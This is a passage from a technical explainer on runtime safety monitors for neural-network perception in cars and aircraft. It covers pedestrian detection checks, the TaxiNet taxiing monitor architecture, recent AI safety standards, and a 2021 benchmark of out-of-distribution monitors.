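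To check the network by rule, a monitor would have to calculate the correct output f(x) for the current image and compare it with the network's output N(x). For traffic lights, f is a short list of conditions, but for pedestrians, engineers know f only for the images that people have labelled. Bensalem and colleagues cite the slogan "data is the new specification" for this situation.

Labelled images are a poor substitute for a definition because they cover so few cases. Even a small colour image of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 levels for each of three colours, has more than 10^72,000 possible versions. SMOF's model checker, by contrast, had to examine only six states for the Kuka robot's arm. Most of the possible images are meaningless noise, but there are still far too many realistic ones to label. Ferreira and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian detector trained on summer images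 that then encounters people in winter clothes.

For some networks, engineers can formally prove that small changes to a particular image do not change the answer. According to Bensalem and colleagues, existing methods can handle only a limited number of neurons or changing inputs. The proof also does not show that the answer is correct. If the network overlooks a pedestrian in the original image, it may overlook the same person in every slightly altered version.

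A complete definition is not necessary for every check, however. Engineers know how large a pedestrian should appear at a given distance. With a typical camera, the height in the image might be

height in pixels = 1,000 × real height / distance.

A person 1.7 metres tall would then appear 85 pixels tall at 20 metres. If the network reports a pedestrian 85 pixels tall at 60 metres, the person would have to be 5.1 metres tall, so either the detection or the distance is wrong. Chen and colleagues, whose work the survey covers, built a monitor that learns the usual sizes of objects in different parts of the image. Harper and colleagues translated official highway code rules into logical conditions that a monitor can test.

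Such checks examine the network's output. They can reject a detection of an impossible pedestrian, but when the network misses a real pedestrian, there is no detection to check. Rushby's kernel had a similar limit because it could block a wrong command but not supply a missing one.

### What another sensor can confirm

Ferreira and colleagues (2021) write that engineers usually cannot confirm or reject a network's classification with external sensors and software that does not use machine learning. This is true of the label "pedestrian", but emergency braking also depends on whether anything is in the way, which lidar or radar can often detect.

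The survey describes a method by Zhou and colleagues that uses lidar to check a network that labels every pixel. If the network labels an area ahead of the car as road, the lidar points there should form a nearly flat surface. If several points are a metre above that surface, something is standing there and the label is wrong, whether the object is a person or a box. Ramanagopal and colleagues instead used a second camera that gives a very similar image. If the network detects a person in only one of the two images, it has probably missed the person in the other. This method fails if the network misses the person in both.

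Ferreira and colleagues judge such comparisons very powerful for tasks that involve geometry, such as locating objects, but inadequate for tasks that only name them. In Tempe, radar and lidar detected the pedestrian more than five seconds before the crash, so a geometric check would have had data to use.

The difficulty is deciding how the car should respond to an object that the monitor cannot name. Consider an object 1 metre from the edge of the lane. A lamp post will stay there, but a pedestrian who walks at 1.39 metres per second could enter the lane in 0.72 seconds. A car that is just too close to stop before reaching the pedestrian must be past that point by then. With the reaction time t and deceleration a given above, this requires

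t + v/(2a) ≤ 0.72, so v ≤ 2 × 7 × (0.72 − 0.2) ≈ 7.3 metres per second,

or about 26 km/h. This estimate ignores the length of the car, which would make the limit stricter. A monitor that treated every object as a possible pedestrian would have to hold the car to that speed beside every post, hedge and parked car within a metre of its lane. The car would be safer but of little use on most city streets.

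Engineers can instead limit the geometric rule to objects already in the lane and rely on the network to identify people who might enter it. The car then makes far fewer needless stops, but it brakes late when the network misses someone. If an overlooked pedestrian steps into the lane 10 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h, the rule triggers the brakes, but the car still hits the pedestrian at about 35 km/h. The second sensor makes the crash less severe, but it does not replace the early warning that the network should have given.

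### Consistency over time

A monitor can also compare the network's outputs from one image to the next. A pedestrian cannot vanish for a tenth of a second and then reappear, so an object that flickers in and out of the network's output indicates an error. Kang and colleagues built a monitor that uses this principle and does not need a definition of a pedestrian.

Suppose the network processes ten images per second and misses a particular pedestrian in 10% of them. If these errors are independent, the probability of missing the pedestrian in five images in a row is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. A monitor that stores recent detections would almost always detect the gap.

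But the errors in successive images are rarely independent, because the images are similar. The network can miss a pedestrian in a dark coat against a dark background in every image. If this happens with 1 pedestrian in 1,000, the rate of complete misses is at least a hundred times the rate calculated above, and the monitor receives no sign of them. The errors in Knight and Leveson's separately written programs were not independent either.

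The comparison also takes time. At 50 km/h, the car travels another 4 metres while the monitor waits for three more images before acting. Braking at the first inconsistency would avoid this delay, but the monitor would then also react to harmless flicker, such as a reflection that the network briefly classifies as a person.

### A checker as complex as the network

Some answers are easier to check than to produce, such as Sha's sorted list or the currents in the brain surgery device.

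No such shortcut is known for checking the answer "this image contains no pedestrian". To confirm it, a checker has to search the whole image for anything that might be a person, which is the network's own task. To do this well, it would need to recognise people in all their variety, so in practice it would be another neural network. Engineers could not examine it rule by rule, as they could ELEKTRA's safety channel.

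A second network may still be worth having as a checker. Ferreira and colleagues discuss ensembles, in which several networks process the same input and disagreement between them serves as a warning. An ensemble needs enough good, independent networks, and a car may not have the computing power to run them all. Differences in architecture and training can make their errors less alike. But the evidence for such a monitor has to be statistical, because nobody can prove that one network will detect another's mistakes.

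The premise about complexity is therefore a strong objection to a checker that must judge the whole image, but a weaker one to a checker with a narrower task. A program that only checks whether lidar points rise above the road in front of the car can be short enough to verify, because it does not have to recognise anything.

### Confidence in a wrong answer

Many networks attach a confidence score to each answer, and a monitor could simply reject answers with low scores. The scores usually come from a function called softmax, which turns the network's raw outputs z into positive numbers that add up to 1:

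pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).

Suppose that for one part of an image the network's raw outputs are 9 for "background", 2 for "pedestrian" and 1 for "vehicle". Softmax gives "background" a score of 99.9%. If a pedestrian is standing there, a monitor that rejects scores below 95% still accepts the wrong answer. Softmax only compares the outputs with one another and does not measure how often such answers are right.

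The same weakness appears with unfamiliar objects. The survey mentions a network trained on Cityscapes, a set of street images with no class for dogs. When a dog crosses the road, softmax still divides 100% of the confidence among the classes the network has, and one of them may receive nearly all of it. Ferreira and colleagues (2021) note that modern networks can be wrong even with 100% confidence.

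Better measures of uncertainty exist. One popular method, Monte Carlo dropout, runs the network several times on the same image with randomly chosen neurons switched off, and treats disagreement between runs as uncertainty. Ferreira and colleagues accept that, in theory, a monitor would need only an accurate measure of the network's uncertainty. But they find that methods with provable accuracy are too slow for a moving machine, and that faster approximations are either still too slow or not reliable enough for safety. Other researchers train a separate monitor on the network's data, but this approach needs its own evidence.

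### When an error is dangerous

Many errors do no harm, although we have so far treated every overlooked pedestrian as equally serious. Ferreira and colleagues report that Dreossi and colleagues looked for the situations in which a network's error causes the system to violate a safety property. In their example of an automated car, errors in obstacle detection were dangerous only for certain combinations of speed and distance to other vehicles.

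In the braking car example, the danger of missing a pedestrian in a single image depends on how far away the pedestrian is. If the network misses a pedestrian 60 metres ahead, the car travels 1.4 metres before the next image and still has over 40 metres more than it needs to stop. If it misses one 17 metres ahead, the car is 15.6 metres away when the next image arrives, but it needs 16.6 metres to stop.

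A monitor cannot use this directly, because it has no distance measurement for a person the network has overlooked. It can, however, get the car's speed from the wheels without a network, and calculate the distance within which an unnoticed person would be in immediate danger. It can then concentrate a lidar check on that area. At 20 km/h, the stopping distance is only 3.3 metres, so the area is much smaller.

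The kind of error matters too. Salay and colleagues developed a method that rates each possible confusion between classes by the severity of the car's resulting action. Mistaking a pedestrian for a street lamp can be fatal, while the same mistake about a tree may change nothing. Ferreira and colleagues suggest using such an analysis while the machine runs. If a network cannot distinguish a car from a truck, the system could fall back on the broader class "vehicle". Similarly, a braking system could brake for an object that might be either a pedestrian or a cyclist.

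The survey calls this line of work promising but says nobody had yet applied it to monitors for learned perception. This approach reduces the problem but does not remove it, because a network that keeps overlooking a pedestrian will eventually do so when the pedestrian is dangerously close.

### After the alarm

A monitor that detects an error still does not provide the correct output, such as a pedestrian's position. Switching to a backup controller, as Simplex does, is not enough, because the backup needs a state estimate too. Ferreira and colleagues point out that for many machines it is hard to design a backup that gets this estimate without machine learning. The usual responses are to hand control to a human driver, who may not react in time, or to brake hard, which can be dangerous on a motorway.

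Sometimes the machine can get a better estimate instead. The survey describes using a higher-resolution sensor on the part of the scene that the monitor flags as doubtful. Such a sensor may be too slow or use too much energy to run continuously, but a brief second look may be feasible. In emergency braking, a second look helps only if the doubt arises early enough.

### Historical reasons for the gap

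Engineers did not develop monitors for camera networks decades ago partly because they had few such networks to monitor. Before the 2010s, learned components rarely had safety-critical roles outside experiments such as NASA's F-15, so the designers of the classical monitors had little reason to ask whether a network had recognised a person.

Safety standards also discouraged artificial intelligence. IEC 61508-3, the software part of the international standard that defines the safety bag, recommends techniques for each safety integrity level. A late draft by IEC (1997) contains these entries:

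| Technique | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety bag | No recommendation | Recommended | Recommended | Recommended |
| Diverse programming | Recommended | Recommended | Recommended | Highly recommended |
| Artificial intelligence for fault correction | No recommendation | Not recommended | Not recommended | Not recommended |

"Not recommended" is weaker than a ban. Under the draft's definition, developers who use such a technique should explain their reasons during safety planning and agree on them with the assessor. The entry also concerns artificial intelligence that corrects faults, not a network that detects pedestrians.

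Engineers have nevertheless treated the entry as general advice. *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post from about 2018 by the chip company Analog Devices, reads the 2010 edition as advising against any use of AI above level 1. It also quotes a more favourable passage from Part 7 of that edition, which says AI can efficiently support supervision in separate channels of a system. The post reports no mention of AI in ISO 26262, the safety standard for cars, although carmakers already seemed to be using AI widely.

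Even if the 1997 table had recommended artificial intelligence at every level, engineers would still have had no definition of a pedestrian to put into a rule. The standards' position had a technical basis as well as a historical one. Perez-Cerrolaza, Abella and colleagues, in *Artificial Intelligence for Safety-Critical Systems in Industrial and Transportation Domains*, note that the most critical systems are allowed about one dangerous failure in a billion hours, whereas people consider 99% accuracy excellent for AI. At ten images per second, a network with 99% accuracy gives a wrong answer every ten seconds on average.

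### What the standards now allow

Recent standards documents describe how developers can justify using AI, rather than discouraging it in general as earlier ones did. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024, gives guidance on AI in safety functions but sets no binding requirements. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) reproduces its text. The report lists the lack of a specification in advance as one of the problems in verifying AI. Its possible remedies include redundancy and a safety monitor, which it calls a supervision function, that keeps a system's behaviour within safe limits.

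The report also sorts AI technology into three classes. As Perez-Cerrolaza and colleagues explain from an earlier draft, they differ in how developers can justify using the technology:

- Class I technology can meet the existing safety standards directly, for example through formal proof.
- Class II technology cannot, but additional measures such as a safety bag make up for this.
- Class III technology cannot meet the standards even with the additional measures available.

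The class of the pedestrian network therefore depends on whether anyone can supply a good enough monitor. Perez-Cerrolaza and colleagues give driver assistance as an example of Class III, because the driver remains responsible for watching the road and taking over. A driverless taxi has no driver to do this. The researchers also doubt that developers can write down all the safety rules for machines in open environments, and warn that too many false alarms can create new hazards.

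A more detailed successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is in preparation. BSI, the British standards body, says existing standards do not cover AI comprehensively, which makes AI hard for industries to adopt. According to the project description in DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the first part will set requirements for AI inside a safety function and for conventional safety functions that protect a system containing AI. The third part, which contains examples, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed in April 2026, according to the project page for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*.

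For cars, the main document is ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, published in December 2024. It applies to production vehicles and covers harm from a network's inadequate outputs as well as from hardware faults and design errors. A carmaker can use it to build an argument, supported by evidence, that no unreasonable risk remains. It concentrates on machine learning but does not cover particular methods, such as deep neural networks, in detail.

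ISO marked ISO PAS 8800 for revision in February 2026 and a month later abandoned a proposal for a second part with general requirements. Work on a technical report about applying the document to practical cases began in June 2026, according to DIN's *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases*.

Railway standards have changed less. iTeh Standards' *Railway Applications* presents an April 2026 draft amendment to EN 50716, the European standard for railway software. The amendment adds guidance on AI but no new technical requirements. It explains that developers normally break a system's requirements down into software components and verify each step. Training a network does not produce this step-by-step breakdown, so developers cannot easily show how much of the network's behaviour their tests cover. The draft lists four problems that nobody can yet be confident of solving, including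 obtaining sufficiently complete training data and checking that the network has learned the right function.

The new documents therefore permit a camera network in a safety function if its developers can justify it, but they give no rule for checking its output. The technical problem remains even though the standards have changed, which suggests that the old discouragement was not its main cause.

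### Checking actions when the state is uncertain

*Silent Failures in Physical AI* (Barak Or, 2026) reviews work on robots and vehicles whose actions come from large learned models. It proposes an authorisation step that checks each action before the system takes it, rather than checking the image that led to it. This step can approve the action, modify it, block it, switch to a fallback or ask a person. A "silent failure" occurs when the system authorises an action that is unsafe in the actual situation, or for which it has too little evidence, and continues to run as if nothing were wrong.

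Instead of trusting a single state estimate, the check considers a set U of states that the machine could be in. Let c(a, s) measure how far action a would violate a safety limit in state s, with zero or less meaning that the action is acceptable. The check approves the action only if

max c(a, s) ≤ 0 over all states s in U.

The action must be safe in the worst state that the evidence allows, and it must satisfy every safety limit the machine has. When a sensor becomes less reliable, U grows and fewer actions pass the check.

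Or's example is a warehouse robot moving at 1.2 metres per second, with a delay of 0.25 seconds and a braking deceleration of 1.6 metres per second squared. Including a margin of 0.2 metres, it needs 0.95 metres to stop. Something blocks part of the robot's view, so it can confirm only 0.8 metres of free space. The check blocks or changes the command because this space is too short, even if the planner rates the aisle as clear with high confidence.

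The method works well when something blocks the view, because the machine can often calculate which areas its sensors do not reach. In the pedestrian case, U could include the possibility that someone is about to step out from behind a parked van. The car would then slow down even though the network had detected nobody.

The result depends on how engineers construct U. If U includes every unidentified object as a possible pedestrian, the car has to pass lamp posts at 26 km/h, as in the earlier calculation. If engineers use the network's labels to exclude objects, the car can drive faster, but when the network confidently labels a pedestrian as a post, U excludes the pedestrian and the check approves an unsafe speed. According to Or, the evidence for setting the size of U includes perception uncertainty and signs of unfamiliar input, so the check still needs a reliable way to tell when the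 network may be wrong.

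## An aircraft that taxis by camera: a network with an independent reference

A neural network that interprets camera images is much easier to check on a runway than on a city street, because engineers know the runway's location in advance and the aircraft has other instruments that measure its movement. *Run-Time Assurance for Learning-Based Aircraft Taxiing* (2020), by Darren Cofer of Collins Aerospace and colleagues, describes a demonstration that used both advantages. The team put a classical monitoring architecture around a network that helps steer an aircraft on the ground.

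### Two numbers from one image

Boeing developed the taxiing system as an experiment. A deep neural network called TaxiNet turns each camera image of the runway into two numbers. The first, the cross-track error, is the aircraft's distance from the centreline in metres. The second, the heading error, is the angle between the aircraft's direction and the centreline. A conventional controller uses these numbers to steer. TaxiNet has 24 layers, according to *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023).

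The main safety property is that the aircraft does not run off the side of the runway. Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, adds the goal of minimising unnecessary stops on the runway.

The network can make dangerous mistakes. Fremont, Chiu and colleagues used the flight simulator X-Plane to search for the system's failures in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020). They then retrained the network on the results, which eliminated several failures but could not show that none remained. *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2022) compared the system with an ideal one that makes no vision errors. The network caused extra safety violations mainly near the left and right edges of the runway, where there is the least room to correct an error.

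### Four monitors and three commands

Three of the four monitors in Cofer's design estimate the cross-track error without using the network. The fourth examines the network's input.

| Monitor | How it works | When the system uses it |
|---|---|---|
| GPS | Adds up the velocities from the satellite receiver to calculate the aircraft's position | Preferred source |
| Computer vision | Finds the painted centreline by conventional edge and pattern detection | When GPS is unavailable or less accurate; also to reset the GPS position |
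| Inertial | Calculates the position from measured accelerations, starting from the best GPS or vision estimate | When GPS and vision are both unavailable |
| Confidence | Checks whether the network's input resembles its training data | To let the aircraft recover after a temporary slowdown or stop |

Adding up measurements also adds up their errors. If the GPS velocity is wrong by a constant 0.05 metres per second, the position is wrong by 3 metres after a minute. A constant error of 0.01 metres per second squared in the acceleration makes the inertial position wrong by 0.5 metres after 10 seconds and by 18 metres after a minute. The vision monitor does not drift this way, so the system can use it to correct the GPS position.

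The monitors use different sensors, but this correction makes them less independent. If the vision monitor mistakes another painted line for the centreline and the system resets the GPS position to match, the GPS monitor picks up the error and can pass it to the inertial monitor. The network and the vision monitor also both need visible markings. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) lists hidden centreline markings among the possible causes of a taxiing aircraft leaving the runway.

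A selector continually chooses the monitor with the highest confidence in its estimate. A program called the contingency manager then commands normal speed, a slower speed or a halt. The team generated both programs from formal specifications, with proofs that the programs satisfy them. These proofs cover the decision logic but not the accuracy of the sensors.

The contingency manager considers where the aircraft would stop as well as where it is now. In a simplified calculation, the aircraft's greatest possible distance from the centreline when it stops is

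y + d sin θ + e,

where y is its estimated distance now, d is the stopping distance, θ is the heading error and e is the uncertainty in y. Suppose the aircraft moves at 25 knots (12.9 metres per second) and points 5 degrees away from the centreline. With a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and a deceleration of 2 metres per second squared, it needs 48 metres to stop and moves 4.2 metres sideways in that distance. If the limit is 10 metres and the uncertainty is 1 metre, the monitor must intervene when the aircraft is 4.8 metres from the centreline.

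At half the speed, the aircraft moves only 1.2 metres sideways while stopping, so the monitor need not stop it until it is 7.8 metres from the centreline. Slowing down can therefore avoid a full stop by giving the network time to improve its estimate and the monitor time to reduce its uncertainty.

In this design, the decision to intervene depends on the aircraft's position, not on whether the network's estimate is right. This makes the problem similar to containing a learned controller with Simplex.

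The network is useful even if other instruments can locate the aircraft, because the monitor's estimate does not need to be as precise as the one the controller uses to steer. A monitor whose estimate is wrong by 2 metres can still keep an aircraft within a 10-metre limit, but an aircraft that steered by that estimate would wander around the centreline. Cofer questions more generally whether engineers can always build monitors and backups that are easier to verify than the network. They could do so here because calculating a position from GPS or inertial measurements does not require recognising anything.

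### Tests with badly trained networks

The team used badly trained networks to imitate unexpected behaviour. One, trained only on morning images, had to guide the aircraft at 4 p.m., and another, trained only on afternoon images, had to guide it at noon. Cofer reports that the monitoring system intervened in both cases to keep the aircraft safe. Collins Aerospace built the demonstration on Boeing's Deep Taxi platform and published videos of the aircraft's behaviour with and without the monitors.

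These examples show that the parts can work together, but Cofer's slides do not give the number of runs or the rates of missed and false alarms. They also do not specify whether the runs were in a simulator or on an aircraft. The defects were in the network's training and did not affect the GPS or inertial measurements, so the examples provide little evidence about a fault that affects the network and its monitors together.

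### The ASTM standard

The architecture follows ASTM F3269, a standard for drones that contain functions developers cannot certify by the usual methods. The team used the first edition, from 2017. The current edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), may also apply to aspects of crewed aircraft.

Like Simplex, the standard combines a safety monitor with a trusted backup, called the recovery function. It adds an input manager that checks incoming data. If several monitors might disagree, the designer must add an arbitrator, such as Cofer's selector. The designer should also specify an acceptable false alarm rate and not use the architecture to compensate for a poorly designed function.

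The standard calls data "assured" if there is enough evidence to trust them. The monitor and the recovery function may use only assured data, so they cannot use TaxiNet's output directly. The input manager can check unassured data, first for valid values and then for consistency with other measurements. For example, a reported cross-track error of zero is a valid value even when the aircraft is 8 metres from the centreline, so only a comparison with another measurement can show that it is wrong.

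ASTM also defines the situations in which the architecture provides protection:

D_RTA = D_M ∩ D_RF.

D_M is the set of situations in which the monitors can detect misbehaviour, and D_RF is the set in which a recovery function can keep the aircraft safe. The designer must ensure that the system operates only where the two overlap. The overlap is large for the taxiing aircraft because its monitors have independent measurements and its recovery function only has to stop the aircraft.

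### Taking away the advantages

#### Without a map

GPS and inertial instruments measure the aircraft's movement, but not the position of a painted line. A movement of 3 metres north is sideways drift on an east-west runway and forward travel on a north-south one. The monitors therefore need stored data about the runway, which Cofer's design includes. Without these data, D_M would include only situations where the vision monitor can find the centreline.

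#### Without a second position sensor

In *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023) studied a taxiing aircraft that could measure its speed reliably but had only a camera for estimating its position and angle. They trained a network to make these estimates using images from clear mornings, and simulated 20 runs in X-Plane with rain starting after 20 seconds. The network's estimates deteriorated as soon as the rain started, and the aircraft ran off the runway in all 20 runs.

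A speed measurement does not reveal sideways drift, so a monitor like Cofer's would have nothing to compare with the network's estimate. Sinha and colleagues instead used an anomaly score, a number meant to rise when the estimate becomes less reliable. To decide which scores should trigger an alarm, they recorded trial runs in which they knew the aircraft's true position, and noted the score when the network's error first exceeded a chosen bound.

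Suppose that N of the recorded runs contain such a fault. The probability that the monitor misses a fault in a new run is then at most

δ + 1/(N + 1),

where δ is a risk level that the engineers choose. To keep the total at 5%, they need at least 20 recorded faults. With fewer, the monitor can meet this limit only by always raising an alarm.

The bound holds however complex the network is, but it assumes that the new run comes from the same range of conditions as the recorded ones. If engineers record faults in rain and the aircraft then encounters snow, they have to add a term to the bound for the difference, and they usually cannot calculate that term tightly. The guarantee therefore depends on having recorded examples of the kinds of failure the aircraft will encounter.

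The aircraft can stop without the camera because stopping requires only a speed measurement. But it may already be near the edge when the alarm comes. Sinha and colleagues' controller therefore accepts a normal steering command only if a safe fallback will remain possible afterwards. They report few false alarms in unfamiliar conditions, and setting up the monitor took far less data than training the network.

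#### In the air

An aircraft in flight cannot stop. In terms of the standard, D_M stays the same but D_RF shrinks.

Sinha and colleagues simulated this problem with a drone that lost its vision system while landing. Their controller had made sure the drone could still climb away, and it did so safely. With an ordinary controller, which assumed the vision system would keep working, the drone crashed. In another simulation, the drone had to cross a road where it could not land. The controller kept a landing area on the near side within reach until it had found a safe path to one on the far side. An airliner can also climb away from a failed landing if it has enough thrust and clear airspace.

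Collins later tested a recovery function for flight. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) describes a collision-avoidance demonstration in which a network planned how to avoid another aircraft and a conventional planner provided a backup. A monitor predicted both aircraft's paths and chose between the two plans. The other aircraft broadcast its position by radio, so the monitor did not depend on a camera-based network to find it. The monitor would not have had this information about an aircraft without a transmitter.

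### Checking a landing against the runway's shape

A map can partly replace a second sensor. In *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025) use a network to locate known runway points, such as corners, in a camera image and to estimate the uncertainty for each point. A program then calculates the aircraft position and orientation that best fit the points, works out where the runway should appear from there, and measures the mismatch.

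The method comes from satellite navigation, where receivers detect a faulty signal by using more measurements than they need. Four runway corners give eight image coordinates. The aircraft's position and orientation together have six unknowns, which leaves two independent checks on the coordinates.

Suppose the network places one corner 20 pixels too far to the left and gives an uncertainty of 2 pixels. The four points no longer form a shape the runway could have from any plausible position, so the monitor rejects the result. But if the network places all four corners 20 pixels to the left, they nearly match the view from an aircraft pointing in a slightly different direction. The monitor may then accept a wrong estimate, and another instrument would have to detect the error.

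Valentin and colleagues do not rely on the network's uncertainty alone, because the network can be confident but wrong on unfamiliar images. They tested the system on runway images and report that the check can detect and reject faulty outputs. The tests did not include flying an aircraft with the system.

### What a safety case must claim

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for its purpose. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote templates for systems with learned components, including one for a learned sensor and one for its monitor. Engineers break a broad claim into smaller ones until evidence can support each directly. They also look for "defeaters", which are reasons to doubt a claim, and answer them with further argument or evidence.

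The monitor template uses three kinds of guard. On the taxiing aircraft, an environment guard could check visibility, a system-health guard could check the GPS receiver, and a system-behaviour guard could check the distance from the centreline. The safety case also has to justify the combination of guards.

For the taxiing aircraft, the main claim could be that network errors will not take it off the runway. This would require at least four smaller claims:

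| Claim | Possible evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| An aircraft within the distance limit has all its wheels on the runway | Dimensions of the runway and aircraft | Snow has narrowed the usable runway |
| The monitor detects a dangerous deviation in time | Measurements of sensor error and reaction time | A vision error has also corrupted the GPS position |
| The aircraft can stop within the predicted distance | Braking tests on dry and wet surfaces | The runway is icy |
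| The monitor rarely fails when the network fails | Tests of both in conditions that make the network fail | Rain hides the markings from the network and the vision monitor |

The fourth claim, about independence, is the hardest to support. Cofer's tests at the wrong time of day are a small example of the evidence required. Bloomfield and colleagues treat the combined performance of the sensor and monitor as a separate part of the argument.

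### Certification

Aircraft developers also have to convince the certification authority. The established software standard, DO-178C, requires them to show that a program does what its requirements specify and nothing else. They do this partly by tracing the code to its requirements and measuring how much of the code the tests exercise. Cofer points out that neither method works for a network, because its weights do not correspond to particular requirements and a few tests can exercise all of its code without revealing unintended behaviour.

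In February 2023 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published guidance on machine learning for comment. An industry committee was also drafting a standard, AS6983, that would require developers to show that their training data were complete and representative, and to test how the network responds to new inputs, small disturbances and conditions near the limits of its intended use.

Cofer thought developers could already make progress with networks whose failure has minor consequences, and with simple networks that have a few well-defined numerical inputs. Simple networks might even qualify for the most critical functions, but complex vision networks could not yet meet the requirements for those functions. TaxiNet's output is simple, but it counts as a complex vision network because its input is an image. Cofer included monitoring based on the ASTM standard among the methods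 that could help, alongside formal proof and better testing.

Valentin and colleagues (2025) wrote that building real systems that meet the proposed requirements was still a challenge. Boeing (2025) reported tests of automated taxiing at NASA's Ames Research Center in California. The system combines digital taxi information, such as maps, with sensor data to steer an aircraft from the gate to the runway. Boeing expects pilots to monitor the aircraft and its surroundings constantly, as they do when an autopilot is flying.

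## Monitors learned from data: a test on 79 datasets and what followed

Three of the four monitors on Cofer's taxiing aircraft measured its position without the network, and the fourth compared the camera image with the network's training data. A car in city traffic rarely has an independent way to confirm who is on the road, so researchers have concentrated on checks like the fourth. In their 2021 benchmark, Ferreira and colleagues call these "data-based monitors", because engineers build them from the network's training data instead of writing rules. Most look for inputs unlike the training data, known as out-of-distribution inputs. Their designers assume that the network is reliable only on familiar inputs.

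### Inputs, internal values and outputs

A data-based monitor can examine the network's input image, its internal values, or its output. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) notes that the European aviation regulator's guidance makes a similar division. It calls the second of these the "situation representation", meaning the network's internal description of the scene.

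#### Reconstruction error

An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and then rebuilds the image from that list. Engineers train it only on familiar images, such as traffic signs, so it rebuilds signs well and most other images badly. The monitor measures the difference between the original and the rebuilt image, called the reconstruction error:

E = (1/n) Σ (xᵢ − yᵢ)².

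Here n is the number of pixels, xᵢ is the brightness of pixel i in the original, and yᵢ is its brightness in the rebuilt image. Suppose a familiar image has four pixels with brightnesses 0.9, 0.8, 0.1 and 0.2, and the autoencoder returns 0.8, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.2. The error is 0.02/4 = 0.005. For an unfamiliar image with brightnesses 0.1, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, it returns 0.6, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2, so the error is 0.66/4 = 0.165. A monitor with a threshold of 0.02 accepts the first image and flags the second.

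#### The box of familiar values

Every neuron in a network produces a number for each image. In a method that Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling published in 2020, engineers run the training images through the trained network and record, for each class, the smallest and largest value of each neuron in one layer. These ranges form a box for the class. Suppose that for stop signs, neuron A ranged from 0.2 to 1.5 and neuron B from 3.0 to 4.1. If the network classifies a new image as a stop sign with A at 0.9 and B at 5.2, the monitor flags the image because B is out of range.

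A box can miss unusual combinations of values. If A and B always rose together during training, the box still accepts an image with a high A and a low B, because both values are within their ranges. Engineers reduce this problem by grouping similar images within each class and fitting a smaller box to each group. A related method records only whether each neuron is on or off, and stores the familiar patterns in a binary decision diagram, much like the one in Py and Ingrand's checker.

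#### Adjusted confidence

An output monitor that relies on softmax scores has to account for the network's overconfidence. In *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)* (2023), Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan trained a network on handwritten digits and then gave it 10,000 pictures of clothing. The network classified about 4,000 of them as digits with a score of 95% or more.

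A method called ODIN adjusts the scores in two ways. It first divides the network's raw outputs z by a number T, called the temperature:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T).

Suppose the raw outputs are 14, 2 and 1 for a familiar image and 9, 2 and 1 for an unfamiliar one. Ordinary softmax gives the top class more than 99.8% in both cases. With T = 3, the top scores are 97% and 86%, so a threshold of 90% separates the two images. In the digit example, Cheng and colleagues found that T = 3 and a threshold of 60% filtered out many of the clothing images while preserving the network's performance on digits.

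ODIN then changes each pixel slightly in the direction that raises the top score, and runs the network again. The score tends to rise more for familiar images, which widens the gap. This reverses a common attack, which changes the pixels to lower the score of the right answer.

### The 2021 benchmark

Ferreira and colleagues tested one monitor of each type: ALOOC (which uses reconstruction error), the box method and ODIN. They monitored LeNet, a small image classifier, which they trained on either German traffic signs in 43 classes or CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles in ten classes.

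They then assembled 79 datasets, each of which mixed ordinary images with one of five kinds of unusual input:

- New classes, such as Belgian signs for a network trained on German ones.
- Adversarial inputs, with small changes intended to make the network fail.
- Distributional shifts, such as familiar objects in snow or fog.
- Noise from small sensor faults or interference.
- Anomalies, meaning sensor failures so severe that the image loses its content, such as a black picture.

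The images arrived one at a time in random order, and the system discarded the network's answer whenever the monitor flagged an image. Ferreira and colleagues measured the rates of missed and false alarms, the share of alarms that were right (precision), and the share of unusual images that the monitor caught (recall). They also used the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, and the Matthews correlation coefficient:

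MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

TP is the number of unusual images flagged, TN the number of ordinary images accepted, FP the number of ordinary images flagged and FN the number of unusual images accepted. A perfect monitor scores 1, random flagging scores about 0, and a monitor that is always wrong scores −1. Plain accuracy can be misleading because, if 80% of the images are unusual, a monitor that flags everything is right 80% of the time even though its alarms carry no information.

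The table gives the MCC for some of the tests:

| Ordinary images | Unusual images | ALOOC | Box | ODIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German signs | Belgian signs | 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.03 |
| German signs | CIFAR-10 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| CIFAR-10 | German signs | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.23 |
| German signs | Adversarial | 0.19 | −0.01 | 0.11 |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | −0.23 | −0.13 | 0.06 |
| German signs | Heavy snow | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.16 |
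| German signs | Heavy fog | −0.28 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| CIFAR-10 | Heavy fog | 0.47 | 0.00 | −0.01 |

Ferreira and colleagues concluded that, overall, the monitors were no more accurate than a random one. ODIN came first on the most datasets, but the differences between the three were not statistically significant.

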